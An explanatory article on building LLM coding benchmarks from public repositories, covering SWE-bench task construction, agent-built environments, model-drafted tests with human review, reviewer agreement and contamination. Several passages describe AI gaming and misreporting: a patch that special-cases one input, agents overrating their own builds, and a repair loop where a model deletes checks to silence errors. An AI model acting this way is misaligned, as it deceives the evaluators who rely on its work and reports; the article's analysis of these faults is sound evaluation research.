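# Building LLM Benchmarks from Open-Source Repositories: Model Pre-Annotation, Human Review and Contamination

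## What a benchmark built from public code contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare AI models. Many coding benchmarks are built from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use and change. Benchmark builders create tasks from real projects on the web, then run tests on the code that a model writes. The models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text and code. They often work as agents, opening files, editing them and running commands over many steps.

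The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, a set of repair tasks from Python projects. Tasks like these are realistic and easy to grade because the projects' programmers have already solved them and written tests. But the programmers wrote those tests for their own use, not to evaluate models, and their solutions are on the public web, where model developers collect training data.

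### Repositories, issues and tests

Much open-source software is hosted on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. GitHub compares a repository to a folder that contains all of a project's files and their revision history. A commit is one saved change to a file or set of files, with a unique ID and a record of who made it and when. The history keeps these commits, so anyone can restore a project to its state just before a particular change, as benchmark builders need to do.

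An issue is a ticket in which somebody reports a fault, suggests an improvement or asks a question. On a public repository, anyone can open one. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes. The people who run the project discuss it, then either reject it or merge the changes into the main copy of the code. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to remove and add.

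A project's test suite consists of small programs that run parts of the project and compare the results with what the developers expect. A test for a calculator might enter 2 + 2 and fail unless the answer is 4. Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it in the same pull request, so that they will notice if the bug returns.

### One task, from issue to score

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. One of its users reported that the function kernS, which turns a line of text into a mathematical expression, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue included the error message, which showed that the function used a variable named kern before giving it a value, and the few lines of code that caused the crash. A developer fixed the function and added a test, and the project merged both. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the resulting benchmark task as an example of a good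 task.

| Part of the task | In the kernS task | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository before the fix | SymPy with the faulty function | Yes |
| Issue text | The crash report and the code that triggers it | Yes |
| Fail-to-pass tests | A check that kernS turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Checks on SymPy features that already worked | No |
| Gold patch | The developers' own repair | No |

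Builders use the gold patch, which is the reference solution, to sort tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they show whether a repair solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and they catch damage to the rest of the program. The scoring software never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so a model can solve the problem in another way.

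To score an answer, the software restores the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and so does a patch the software cannot apply. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks an older feature therefore scores zero, as an empty patch would. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

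OpenAI's reviewers gave the kernS task the best possible marks on two questions. The issue makes clear what a solution must do, and the test checks the input the user complained about without prescribing how to repair the function. Both judgements concern whether the task is fair to a correct solution. They don't rule out a patch that only recognises this one string and returns the expected expression, which would also pass the new test.

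### How the original SWE-bench chose its tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from the Python packages downloaded most in August 2023, reasoning that widely used projects tend to have better documentation and tests. They scraped 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories. A first filter kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue (found by an automated search for phrases such as "fixes #24") and changed at least one test file, leaving 11,407 candidates.

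The program then turned each candidate into a task. It copied the issue's title and text but left out comments posted after the developer started committing the solution, since these might give away the answer. It split the pull request by file name, using changes to test files as the hidden tests and all other changes as the gold patch.

The last filter automatically ran each candidate's tests, first without the gold patch and then with it. For this, the team worked out by hand which version of Python and which packages each release of each project needed. The filter discarded a candidate if any step of the installation or the run broke down, or if no test went from failing to passing. It also discarded tasks whose tests appeared to call a function or class that only the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess such a name from the issue. The filters together left 2,294 tasks, about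 one for every 41 pull requests.

Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the tasks and SymPy another 386, so these two projects account for more than half of the score. Flask, a smaller web framework, supplies 11. The median task has a 140-word description, a gold patch of about 15 lines, 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so a single test typically determines whether the model has solved the problem.

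In the original SWE-bench tests in 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that software developers had screened for OpenAI, was 80.9%. That figure comes from OpenAI's post *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

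### Drafting, checking and judging

People wrote everything in the original SWE-bench during their ordinary work, and software selected what to include. The pipeline had no step where a person checked that each issue matched its tests. Later benchmark builders added that step, and many also used models to write some of the material.

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write a whole web application from a list of requirements. It uses 46 small open-source projects, such as calculators and mini games. The source code was public, but the projects lacked a precise list of what each program should do for its user, with tests for every entry. Writing one by hand is slow, so LLM agents with separate roles read the code and drafted 244 requirements and 703 tests, and people corrected and added to the drafts. Having a model write a draft for a person to review is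 called pre-annotation, and a group of model calls that divides up the work like this is called a multi-agent annotator.

After the model drafted a test, software ran it against the original project, where it should pass, and returned any error messages to the model so it could try again. For human verification, people compared the requirements with the running application, corrected the tests, and took over the scripts that the model could not get to work.

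Other benchmarks differ in the details, but usually a model writes a draft, builders check it by running the code, and a person then reviews it. Running the code is easy to automate, but it shows only that a test runs and that the original project passes it, which is also true of a test that checks nothing. Builders therefore rely on people to judge whether a test measures what the requirement describes.

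### Measuring agreement between reviewers

People disagree, so careful builders give the same items to several reviewers and measure how often their verdicts match. The plain percentage flatters them. If reviewers accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if none of them reads the items. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for any number of reviewers, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

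Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if reviewers assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions.

Suppose reviewers agree on 90% of pairs and accept 80% of items. Two reviewers labelling at random at that rate would both accept an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, which means the reviewers' agreement is roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. If they had accepted 95% of items, chance agreement would be 0.905, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

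Liu and colleagues had five annotators judge a trial batch of projects separately, and rewrote their guidelines if kappa was below 0.8. On a widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs rest on the opinion of the two statisticians who proposed it. Kappa also measures consistency, not accuracy, so five reviewers who all overlook the same flaw agree perfectly.

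### Three ways an item can mislead

A benchmark item's tests can reject a correct solution. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. A model that made the setting work would fail. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. The prompt is underspecified because the issue text never mentions a warning, and the tests are overly strict because they require one exact sentence.

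A benchmark can also accept a wrong answer if it has low-coverage tests, which check too little of the required behaviour. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from SymPy. When programmers defined their own variant of the library's Permutation type, some operations returned the ordinary type instead. The gold patch corrects this throughout the file. A coding agent called Bloop corrected only some of the places, and its patch failed once stronger tests checked which type was returned. In another SymPy task, the opening example in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a generated patch passed the benchmark's tests even though it stopped SymPy from raising an error that it should still raise.

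The model may also have known the answer already. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, who will do better than students who have never seen them even if they don't memorise them. Reading the task can't reveal this fault because it depends on the model as well as the task, so the same task can be a fair test of one model and worthless for another.

Overly strict tests lower scores, while low-coverage tests and answers the model has already seen raise them, so a plausible total score can contain errors in both directions. These faults also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated detail that a strict test requires, and will then outscore an equally able model that has seen only the issue.

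### Leakage, contamination and the training cutoff

Leakage, in the broad sense, is any route by which a task's answer reaches the tested model, in training or during the test. Contamination is leakage through training, which happens when the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. If an agent with web access looks up the merged pull request during a task, that is leakage but not contamination, and cleaning the training data would not prevent it.

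*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) treats the two words as synonyms, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition in the field. An exact duplicate of a task in the training data clearly counts as a copy, and *LessLeak-Bench* also counts any sample with the same meaning. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) reports disagreement about reworded copies, since it is hard to tell whether a model that answers correctly has recalled the original or reasoned its way to the answer. For code, the broad definition seems safer, because renaming the variables in a repair doesn't change what it does.

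A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes it from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a training cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The training cutoff is the one that matters for contamination, because a fix that a project published in March 2025 could have been in the training data even though the model's general knowledge of that month is limited.

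A task can have contaminated a model only if its solution appeared before the model's training cutoff. Every task in the original SWE-bench dates from 2023 or earlier, and Claude Fable 5 was trained on data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. That left more than two years for the tasks to spread. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so a developer who excludes the original repository from the training data may still include a copy.

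## Choosing repositories and checking that they run

Most public code can't become a benchmark task. Many projects have no tests, many fail to install on a fresh machine, and some have tests that pass on one run and fail on the next. Benchmark builders filter these out in stages, usually starting with the quickest checks. They search for candidates, set minimums for popularity and activity, select code changes of a suitable size, build each project, and run its tests more than once.

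### Searching and setting thresholds

For E2EDev, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "mini project" and "web application" and kept repositories with more than 500 stars, which left 158 candidates. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it, so a high star count shows that many people have noticed the project.

Larger benchmarks combine stars with signs of activity. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, presented SWE-bench-Live, a set of repair tasks that they planned to extend every month. They began with 8,577 Python repositories with more than 1,000 stars. They required more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies that other users make to work on the code) and a codebase at least 60% Python, which left 3,316. A licence check reduced these to 2,609, and 93 of them supplied tasks for the first release.

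Thresholds also save computing time. To build *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected tasks in 20 programming languages, mainly for training models. For common languages such as Python, Java and Go, they required at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which kept about 20% of the repositories but about 80% of the tasks. For rarer languages they required only 10 stars and one closed issue, since a stricter rule would have left very little material.

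Requiring tests and a linked issue removes far more candidates than the popularity rule does. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 8.6 million came with tests, and 805,598 of those also had a linked issue. The team discarded the rest before running any code.

Builders also limit the size of a task. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. It excludes edits of one to ten lines, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Upper limits are also common. For example, the first version of SWE-rebench accepted only tasks that changed between 1 and 15 files (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025).

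Deng and colleagues also required projects to be actively maintained, and they capped each repository at 100 tasks so that a model gains little from being unusually good at one codebase. They report a range of 50 to 100 tasks per repository. Their two open-source sets fit this, averaging 66 and 72, but the 18 private codebases they bought from start-ups supply only 276 tasks, or about 15 each.

### Checking by hand

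In E2EDev, people opened and used the candidate applications. Liu and colleagues recruited five annotators with computing degrees and training in software development, who judged each project on three criteria:

- Executability: the application loads in the current version of Chrome, shows its main screen and produces no serious errors in the browser's log.
- Functionality: each component does what it should. A calculator handles its operators, for example, and a game of tic-tac-toe recognises a win.
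- Suitability: a person or a model can test the project in about five minutes, without setting up a database or obtaining access keys for outside services.

A project had to meet all three criteria. In a trial batch of ten randomly chosen projects, the annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.47. After they rewrote the unclear criteria, it rose to 0.83 in the next round. In the main phase, all five annotators judged the same 10% of the projects, with a kappa of 0.79, and divided up the rest. They kept 46 of the 158 projects.

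These kappas come from about ten and sixteen projects, so one or two different votes could have changed them noticeably. The difference between 0.83 and 0.79 means little, but the jump from 0.47 suggests that trained developers can interpret "works properly" quite differently until someone defines it. A single annotator made the decision for about nine projects in ten.

A browser can run E2EDev's projects as they are, but most repositories need a particular version of the programming language, dozens of other packages, and sometimes a compiler. Builders usually package all of this as a Docker image, a frozen copy of a small operating system with the project installed. Anyone can use the image to start an identical working copy, called a container. A Dockerfile lists the commands that create the image.

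Deng and colleagues had professional engineers write the Dockerfiles for SWE-Bench Pro and refine them until the code and its tests ran. Software then ran the tests on the gold patch several times and dropped any task whose tests did not pass consistently. Finally, people checked the fail-to-pass tests and removed those that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. If no test was left, they dropped the task.

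Zhang and colleagues cite two examples of how slow this work is. Preparing the environments for SWE-Gym, a training set built from 11 repositories, took more than 200 hours, and 68 annotators took about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench.

### How agents build environments

The difficulty is partly that a project's dependencies change after it is written. A project from 2022 may list a package without a version number, so the installer fetches the current version, which may no longer work with the old code. Whoever builds the environment has to work out what the project needed at the time, often from incomplete instructions.

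Zhang and colleagues automated this with a tool, RepoLaunch. A model first picks the files likely to explain the setup, such as the README and the configuration for automated testing. It then chooses a basic image with the right language version and starts a container. Inside the container, an agent works at the command line, installing packages, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. It can search the web if it gets stuck. A second agent then runs the tests and either accepts the result or returns the failures to the first. Once the tests pass, the software saves the container as an image. To deal with old projects, the team redirected the package installer to a server that hides every version released after the task's starting commit.

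Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Factory*, divided the job among four agents, which together they call SWE-Builder:

1. The repository explorer collects the dependencies, test commands and setup instructions.
2. The environment manager writes the Dockerfile.
3. The test manager writes a script that runs the tests relevant to the issue.
4. The test analyst builds the image, applies the gold patch and runs the script. If the build breaks or a test fails, it reads the error log and tells the responsible agent what to change.

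The cycle runs at most five times. SWE-Builder also stores every setup that worked and offers it as a starting point for tasks from nearby versions of the same project, which often need almost the same environment.

The first SWE-rebench used a simpler, fixed procedure. A model read the installation files and wrote up to three recipes, software tried them, and the model used the error log to correct a failed recipe. Badertdinov and colleagues obtained a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories, and ended with 21,336 tasks from 153,400 candidates. For the second version, the team switched to an agent that works inside the container. On 103 tasks with known correct setups, the fixed procedure succeeded 12% of the time on the first attempt and the best agent configuration 27%.

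*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier tool of the same name from Python to nine languages and from Linux to Windows. It also added a final stage in which an agent writes both the commands that rebuild the project after an edit and a small program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures. Earlier benchmark builders had often written that program by hand for each project.

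### Success rates and costs

| Builder | Tried on | Counted as success | Success rate | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Builder (Guo and colleagues) | 671 issues from 12 well-known repositories | A person confirms that tests go from failing to passing | 40% | $0.045 per issue |
| SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov and colleagues) | 21,692 repositories, one attempt each | The project installs and its tests run | About 20% | $0.087 per repository |
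| RepoLaunch, 2026 version (Li and colleagues) | GitHub issues in nine languages | Most of the project's tests pass | About 80% | $1.70 per task |

These rates come from different projects, models and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The prices are per attempt, so at a 40% success rate, $0.045 per issue comes to about $0.11 per usable task. Machine time adds to the cost of the models. Badertdinov and colleagues spent about $1,900 on the setup agent, then needed roughly 26,400 hours of machine time to build and check the individual tasks.

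Agents tend to overrate their own work. SWE-Builder accepted 57% of its environments, but people confirmed only 40% of the total, so about three in ten of those it accepted were unusable. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu et al., 2025) compared SWE-Builder with an early version of RepoLaunch on 334 issues from 40 repositories. Averaged over several models, SWE-Builder solved 31% and RepoLaunch 9%, although RepoLaunch had reported success on 22%. The task was harder because the agents also had to write a test that reproduced the issue. The later RepoLaunch seems much more reliable at judging its own builds. Li and colleagues had people inspect 100 builds that its checking agent had accepted, and only two were incomplete.

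Many published build rates come from cheap or older models and probably understate what current agents can do. On 152 tasks from human-checked benchmarks, RepoLaunch built 80% with a GPT-5 model and 91% with Claude Sonnet 5. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports rates of 67% to 91% on 54 scientific repositories, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 52% for other tools it tested.

Other recent work builds on the same methods. With *BenchMeUp* (2026), researchers describe the benchmark they want in ordinary language and agents work out how to build it. *Change2Task* (2026) starts with a repository that already runs and draws additional tasks from its history to get more use from each resource-intensive setup.

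### Running the tests, then running them again

A working environment doesn't guarantee a usable task. Li and colleagues started with 2,200 C and C++ candidates, and a model removed those with unreliable descriptions, leaving 997. RepoLaunch built 822 of these and could extract test results from 710, but only 253 had a test that went from failing to passing. Faulty builds don't seem to explain this last drop, since the same tool kept 91.5% of tasks from benchmarks where people had already confirmed such a test. Many ordinary pull requests don't contain one. In *SWE-Next* (2026), another automated collection, 74.5% of 102,582 candidate changes improved no test result, and only 2.2% became tasks.

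Automatic checks can also count a test that cannot start as a test that failed. Guo and colleagues used the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, to tell whether a test run had passed. People who read the logs found that in 60 of the 778 tasks this method accepted, the tests had not really failed before the gold patch because they could not start. In one example from the Python library attrs, the test imports a function called to_bool, which only the gold patch creates. A model that wrote the same function under the name to_boolean would score zero. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such cases in the original SWE-bench, and an automated pipeline has to do the same to avoid producing overly strict tests.

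The final check looks for flaky tests, which can pass or fail on identical code because they depend on timing, the order in which tests run, or an outside website. A single flaky test can make a correct patch fail. Zhang and colleagues repeated their validation runs and kept only tasks with the same results each time. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and lost 970 of 33,049 (3%). *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) excluded 43 of 565 prepared projects because the original code gave no stable reference result.

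Three runs reliably catch only tests that fail often. A test that fails at random once in 20 runs will pass three times in a row with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. Tests can also become less stable after release, because some use packages or web pages that later change or disappear. A saved image only partly protects against this.

### What the filters leave out

Few candidate repositories end up in a benchmark. *GitBug-Java* (2024) started with 66,042 Java repositories that had at least 20 stars, were under 200 megabytes and were not archived, but could run the tests of only 1,363 on a local machine. SWE-rebench V2 has tasks from 3,617 of the 145,306 repositories it started with. The remaining repositories differ from the rest in several ways, so losing the others affects more than the cost of building a benchmark.

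In *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability*, Sulír and Porubän (2016) took a random sample of open-source Java projects and ran the standard build command on 7,264 of them without manual intervention. The build failed for 38%, most often because of missing or incompatible packages.

| Median | Build succeeded | Build failed |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | 70 | 101 |
| Age | 722 days | 841 days |
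| Time since last update | 174 days | 312 days |
| Stars | 3 | 2 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in stars is not. This kind of executability filter therefore removes larger, older and more neglected projects. Popularity affects which repositories are selected mainly through the star thresholds that benchmark builders set beforehand.

Agents can get many projects running where a standard command fails. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, criticise an earlier benchmark, R2E, for trying one default installation method and discarding every project where it failed. Simple standard commands were enough for only 20% of the tasks that Fu and colleagues assembled, so a filter like R2E's could have removed about four in five.

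Some of the bias remains even with agents. Li and colleagues found that RepoLaunch does best on small repositories, which are simple, and on large ones, which tend to be well documented and well maintained. In the Java study, by contrast, larger projects failed more often. The difference may be that an agent, unlike a fixed command, can use good documentation. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five projects that their own agent could not set up. In four, the installation instructions were at least two links away from the main page, and in three, the only documented way to run the tests needed Docker containers, which the agent did not support. SWE-rebench V2 puts each project in a single container, so even with a better model it would exclude many systems that need a separate database or several cooperating services.

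Whether an agent sets up a repository correctly also depends partly on luck. When Badertdinov and colleagues gave their best agent configuration ten attempts at each of the 103 test tasks instead of one, the share it set up correctly rose from 27% to 63%. They allowed one attempt per repository in the real run to save money, so many of the projects they discarded were probably buildable.

A project can also pass its tests and still not work for a user. *HerAgent* (2026) distinguishes between whether a project installs, whether its tests run, and whether a user can run the program, and reports a clear gap between the last two. E2EDev's annotators checked that each application worked by using it, but their five-minute limit introduced a different bias, towards small programs that run entirely in a browser.

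To see whether popularity affects scores, Vergopoulos and colleagues built two new benchmarks with an automated setup tool. SWEE-Bench draws on the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. Of these, 2,377 had a suitable licence and pull request. The tool could set up 514 of those, and 366 supplied tasks. These 366 have a median of 365 stars, compared with 16,000 for the original SWE-bench, but each still has at least 100,000 downloads a month. SWA-Bench uses 44 applications, which people run directly, rather than libraries that programmers build into other software.

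The fixes in the new sets are much larger, averaging 170 lines in SWEE-Bench and 104 in SWA-Bench, compared with 41 in SWE-bench. With GPT-4o, the same agent resolved 16.6% of tasks in SWE-bench, 15.1% in SWEE-Bench and 10.2% in SWA-Bench. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it resolved between 8% and 9% in all three. Within each benchmark, a project's star count was not significantly related to whether the agent succeeded, but longer fixes were clearly associated with failure. Benchmarks built from popular libraries may therefore be easier mostly because their fixes are short.

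Popularity could still raise scores through contamination. People copy and discuss well-known code in more places, so a model is more likely to have trained on it. Vergopoulos and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's score fell from 12.2% to 7.2% on SWA-Bench, but only from 15.4% to 15.2% on SWEE-Bench, which uses less popular projects. They read this as a sign that popular projects are more prone to contamination.

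However, the evidence is weak. Of six such comparisons, covering three models on two benchmarks, only this one was statistically significant. If the six were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with a larger drop on the less popular projects, though neither of its drops was significant.

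## How models draft requirements and tests

To become a benchmark task, a repository that builds and runs still needs a description of what the model should produce and tests to check the result. For E2EDev, Liu and colleagues built a framework of agents that drafts both from the source code. All the agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The tested model has to build each application from scratch, so it needs more than a short summary. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for descriptions such as "manage words" for a dictionary tool, which could mean editing entries or bookmarking them. A test for either feature would be unfair to a model that built the other.

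### Naming the parts of the page

A test of a web application has to find the right button before clicking it, and test scripts often do this by the button's position or the words on it. A model that builds the application from scratch will lay out the page differently, so such a script would fail even if the program works.

Liu and colleagues start with a pre-annotation step, in which agents add an attribute called data-testid to each component in the source code that a user can see or operate. The attribute holds a name, such as "submit-button", and does not affect how the page looks or works. One set of instructions covers HTML files, which define the page's structure. Another covers JavaScript files, which control its behaviour and can create new components while the application runs. The agents see the whole project so that they can keep names consistent across files, and they must not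 change any other code.

People then check that the model's edits have not broken the application. They found no problems in any of the 46 projects.

The names later appear in the requirements so that the tested model can use them. This avoids the unguessable names that Jimenez and colleagues had to filter out of SWE-bench, but it works only if the spelling is consistent. In the virtual piano example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the attribute is "data-test-id" in the overview for the tested model but "data-testid" in the first requirement and the test script. If a model followed the overview, the script would not find the piano's keys.

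### From source code to requirements

Next, a code analyser lists the buttons, input fields and links in the HTML, then the JavaScript functions that respond to clicks and typing. It also notes which function controls which component. A second agent, the requirement extractor, uses this list and the source code to write the requirements. Each one describes a situation, something the user does and how the application should respond. The extractor leaves out speed, security and anything else that a user can't observe on the page.

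It also writes a short overview of the application, including its default settings and the outside files it needs. For the piano, these include the starting volume and the names of the sound files. Without these details, a model could write an otherwise correct piano and still fail because its code used the wrong file name.

People then correct the draft against the running application. This catches requirements that the drafting model misread or made up, but it can't easily catch faults in the original program. If a calculator rounds a number wrongly, the drafting model may turn the wrong result into a requirement, and a reviewer will find that it matches the running calculator. A model being evaluated would then fail the test if its calculator rounded correctly.

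### From requirements to scenarios

For every approved requirement, a test-case agent writes several scenarios in Gherkin, a format for describing software behaviour in ordinary language. A scenario has three kinds of step:

- Given: the starting point, for example that the page is open and the piano keys are visible.
- When: what the user does, such as clicking a key.
- Then: what should happen as a result.

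The agent labels each scenario as normal use, an edge case or an error. It must give exact values where it knows them, refer to components by their data-testid names, and make each scenario independent of the others.

Five people with software testing experience review the scenarios. They correct unclear steps, remove wrong scenarios and add new ones. They need to add scenarios because source code doesn't show all the unusual ways people use a program, so the agent tends to miss some.

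The framework then revises the requirement to match the approved scenarios. For example, one calculator test enters several operators in a row and checks that the display keeps only the last. Few developers would guess this rule from a request for a calculator, so the requirement has to include it. This step addresses underspecified prompts, but it also makes the requirements, which average 64 words, much more detailed than most users' requests.

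### From scenarios to scripts

A test automation agent turns each scenario into a Python script. It writes one function for every step, using Selenium, which lets a program operate a web browser. Behave, a testing framework, reads the scenario and calls the matching functions in order.

Software checks the script in two stages. The first is a dry run, in which Behave checks that every step has a usable function without running the test. If something is missing, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times. Scripts took 1.47 rounds on average.

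In the second stage, Behave runs the script on the original application. If a step fails, the model uses the log to rewrite the function, up to six times. The scripts took 4.62 runs on average. A fifth were still failing at the limit, and a person finished them. If those scripts used all six runs, the rest averaged about 4.3, so most first drafts did not work.

| Stage | Model's draft | Automatic check | What people do |
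|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Names for the page's components | None | Check that the application still works |
| Requirements | What the application should do | None | Compare with the running application and correct |
| Scenarios | Given-When-Then tests | None | Correct, remove and add |
| Scripts | Python code for each step | Dry run, then full runs on the original application | Finish scripts that still fail after six runs |

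People also score the requirements and scenarios before a senior reviewer settles the wording. But under the procedure Liu and colleagues published, a script goes to a person only if it keeps failing, so nobody has to read one that passes, even if it passes because it checks nothing.

The repair loop makes this more likely because the model's task is to remove an error message, and deleting a difficult check does that as effectively as fixing it. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to preserve each step's purpose, but the automatic checks can't verify that it did.

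### Yield and cost

The 244 requirements and 703 tests average about five requirements and 15 tests per project. A typical test has a 109-word scenario and 61 lines of Python, so the scripts total roughly 43,000 lines.

People changed about 20% of the drafted requirements, about 50% of the scenarios and under 20% of the scripts. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rate for scenarios to vague wording. The scenarios usually matched the requirements but weren't specific enough for the next agent to turn into code.

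Annotation and checking took an average of 3.5 hours per project, and the quickest project took 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether these figures combine all the reviewers' hours. GPT-4o cost about $0.48 per project, or $22 for the whole benchmark, so nearly all the expense was people's time. A current model's drafts would probably need fewer corrections, but even a free model would save very little money unless people also spent less time checking its drafts.

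### The comparison with manual annotation

Before building the framework, Liu and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which five people spent a week writing requirements and tests with the help of a chatbot. Each person worked on nine projects that no one else had and one that all five shared.

| | Chatbot and no fixed procedure | Multi-agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Five, with no background in software testing | Five, with experience in software testing |
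| Projects finished per person | 5 | About 9 |
| Tests per project | 6.5 | 15 |
| Tests that run | About 80% | 100% |
| Agreement on tests (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.23 | About 0.79 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their framework improves quality, coverage, consistency and efficiency. It may well do so, but the annotators changed along with the method, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the framework. Experienced testers would probably have written more and better tests with the chatbot too. Both groups used a language model, so the comparison also doesn't show how either method compares with unaided work.

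The two kappas are even harder to compare. The kappa of 0.23 is based on only 14 distinct test cases from the five annotators, and it seems to measure whether people working separately thought of the same tests. Reviewers in the later group judged shared drafts, and agreeing that a test is acceptable is much easier than independently coming up with the same one. Reviewers may also agree because the same draft has influenced them all.

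Liu and colleagues also never explain how they calculated the 0.79 for tests, which is the same figure they report for agreement on which projects to include. Their reviewers repeated the process whenever kappa was 0.7 or lower, so the high final value was partly a result of the procedure. A fairer experiment would have the same experienced testers use both methods, on different projects assigned at random.

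The labour figures are more useful than the comparison. They show that people rewrote half of the scenarios even though the agent had the full source code and an approved requirement.

### A piano that doesn't have to play

The first requirement for the virtual piano has two parts. When the user clicks a key, the application must play the matching sound file, and it must highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The test script does the following:

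1. It opens the page and waits up to ten seconds for the A key to appear.
2. It clicks the key.
3. For the step "the system must play the sound", it runs a function that contains only the word "pass".
4. It checks that the key is highlighted.
5. It waits 150 milliseconds and checks that the highlight has gone.

The sound step contains only "pass", a Python statement that does nothing. Behave marks a step as passed if its function finishes without an error, so this step can't fail. A blank page would fail the test at the first step because there is no key to find, but a piano with working highlights and no sound would pass, even though playing sounds is the application's main purpose.

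The agent probably left the step empty because Selenium can inspect a page but can't detect its audio output. A script could still test the sound indirectly, for instance by replacing the browser's play function with one that records which file the page tries to play.

The same test could also reject a correct piano. The highlight lasts 150 milliseconds, so on a slow machine the script might check for it too late. The agent's general instructions require a one-second pause after every click, which would have made this test fail every time, but the printed script leaves the pause out.

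Liu and colleagues take their tests' 100% pass rate on the original applications as a sign of high quality. That rate doesn't show whether the tests reject incorrect programs, since 703 scripts containing only "pass" would also achieve it. Checking this requires running the tests on programs known to be incorrect.

Some evidence suggests that most of E2EDev's tests check more than this one does. When Liu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 build the applications from a single prompt, the applications passed 63% of the tests and fully met 49% of the requirements, so many tests do fail on imperfect programs. People also tried a sample of model-built applications and judged whether they met the requirements. Their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones at a Cohen's kappa (a version for two raters) of 0.74. That is fairly good agreement, but a number of tests could still be like the piano's.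 The benchmark is public, so anyone could search the scripts for empty steps.

### Tests that must fail on a dummy

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a finished program and its user documentation, but not its source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

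About 70% of these projects already had tests, but nearly all of those tests check individual functions in the original code. A rewritten program may not contain those functions or even be in the same language. Yang and colleagues therefore had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests that run the program and compare its output with the original's. The agent also reused suitable existing tests, which make up about a fifth of the total.

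*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) introduces E2EDevBench, which is unrelated to E2EDev despite the similar name. The benchmark pairs 50 Python projects with requirements that people have verified, and uses the developers' own tests as a reference for evaluation.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the agent to write tests. A single request for a full set of tests produced about 28 per program. Six narrower requests, on topics such as help messages and configuration, produced about 52. In the third method, which they adopted, the agent received a running measurement of line coverage (the share of the program's lines that run during the tests) and kept writing tests for the parts it had missed. This method produced a median of about 750 tests, which covered 80% of the lines on average, compared with 57% for the projects'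 own tests.

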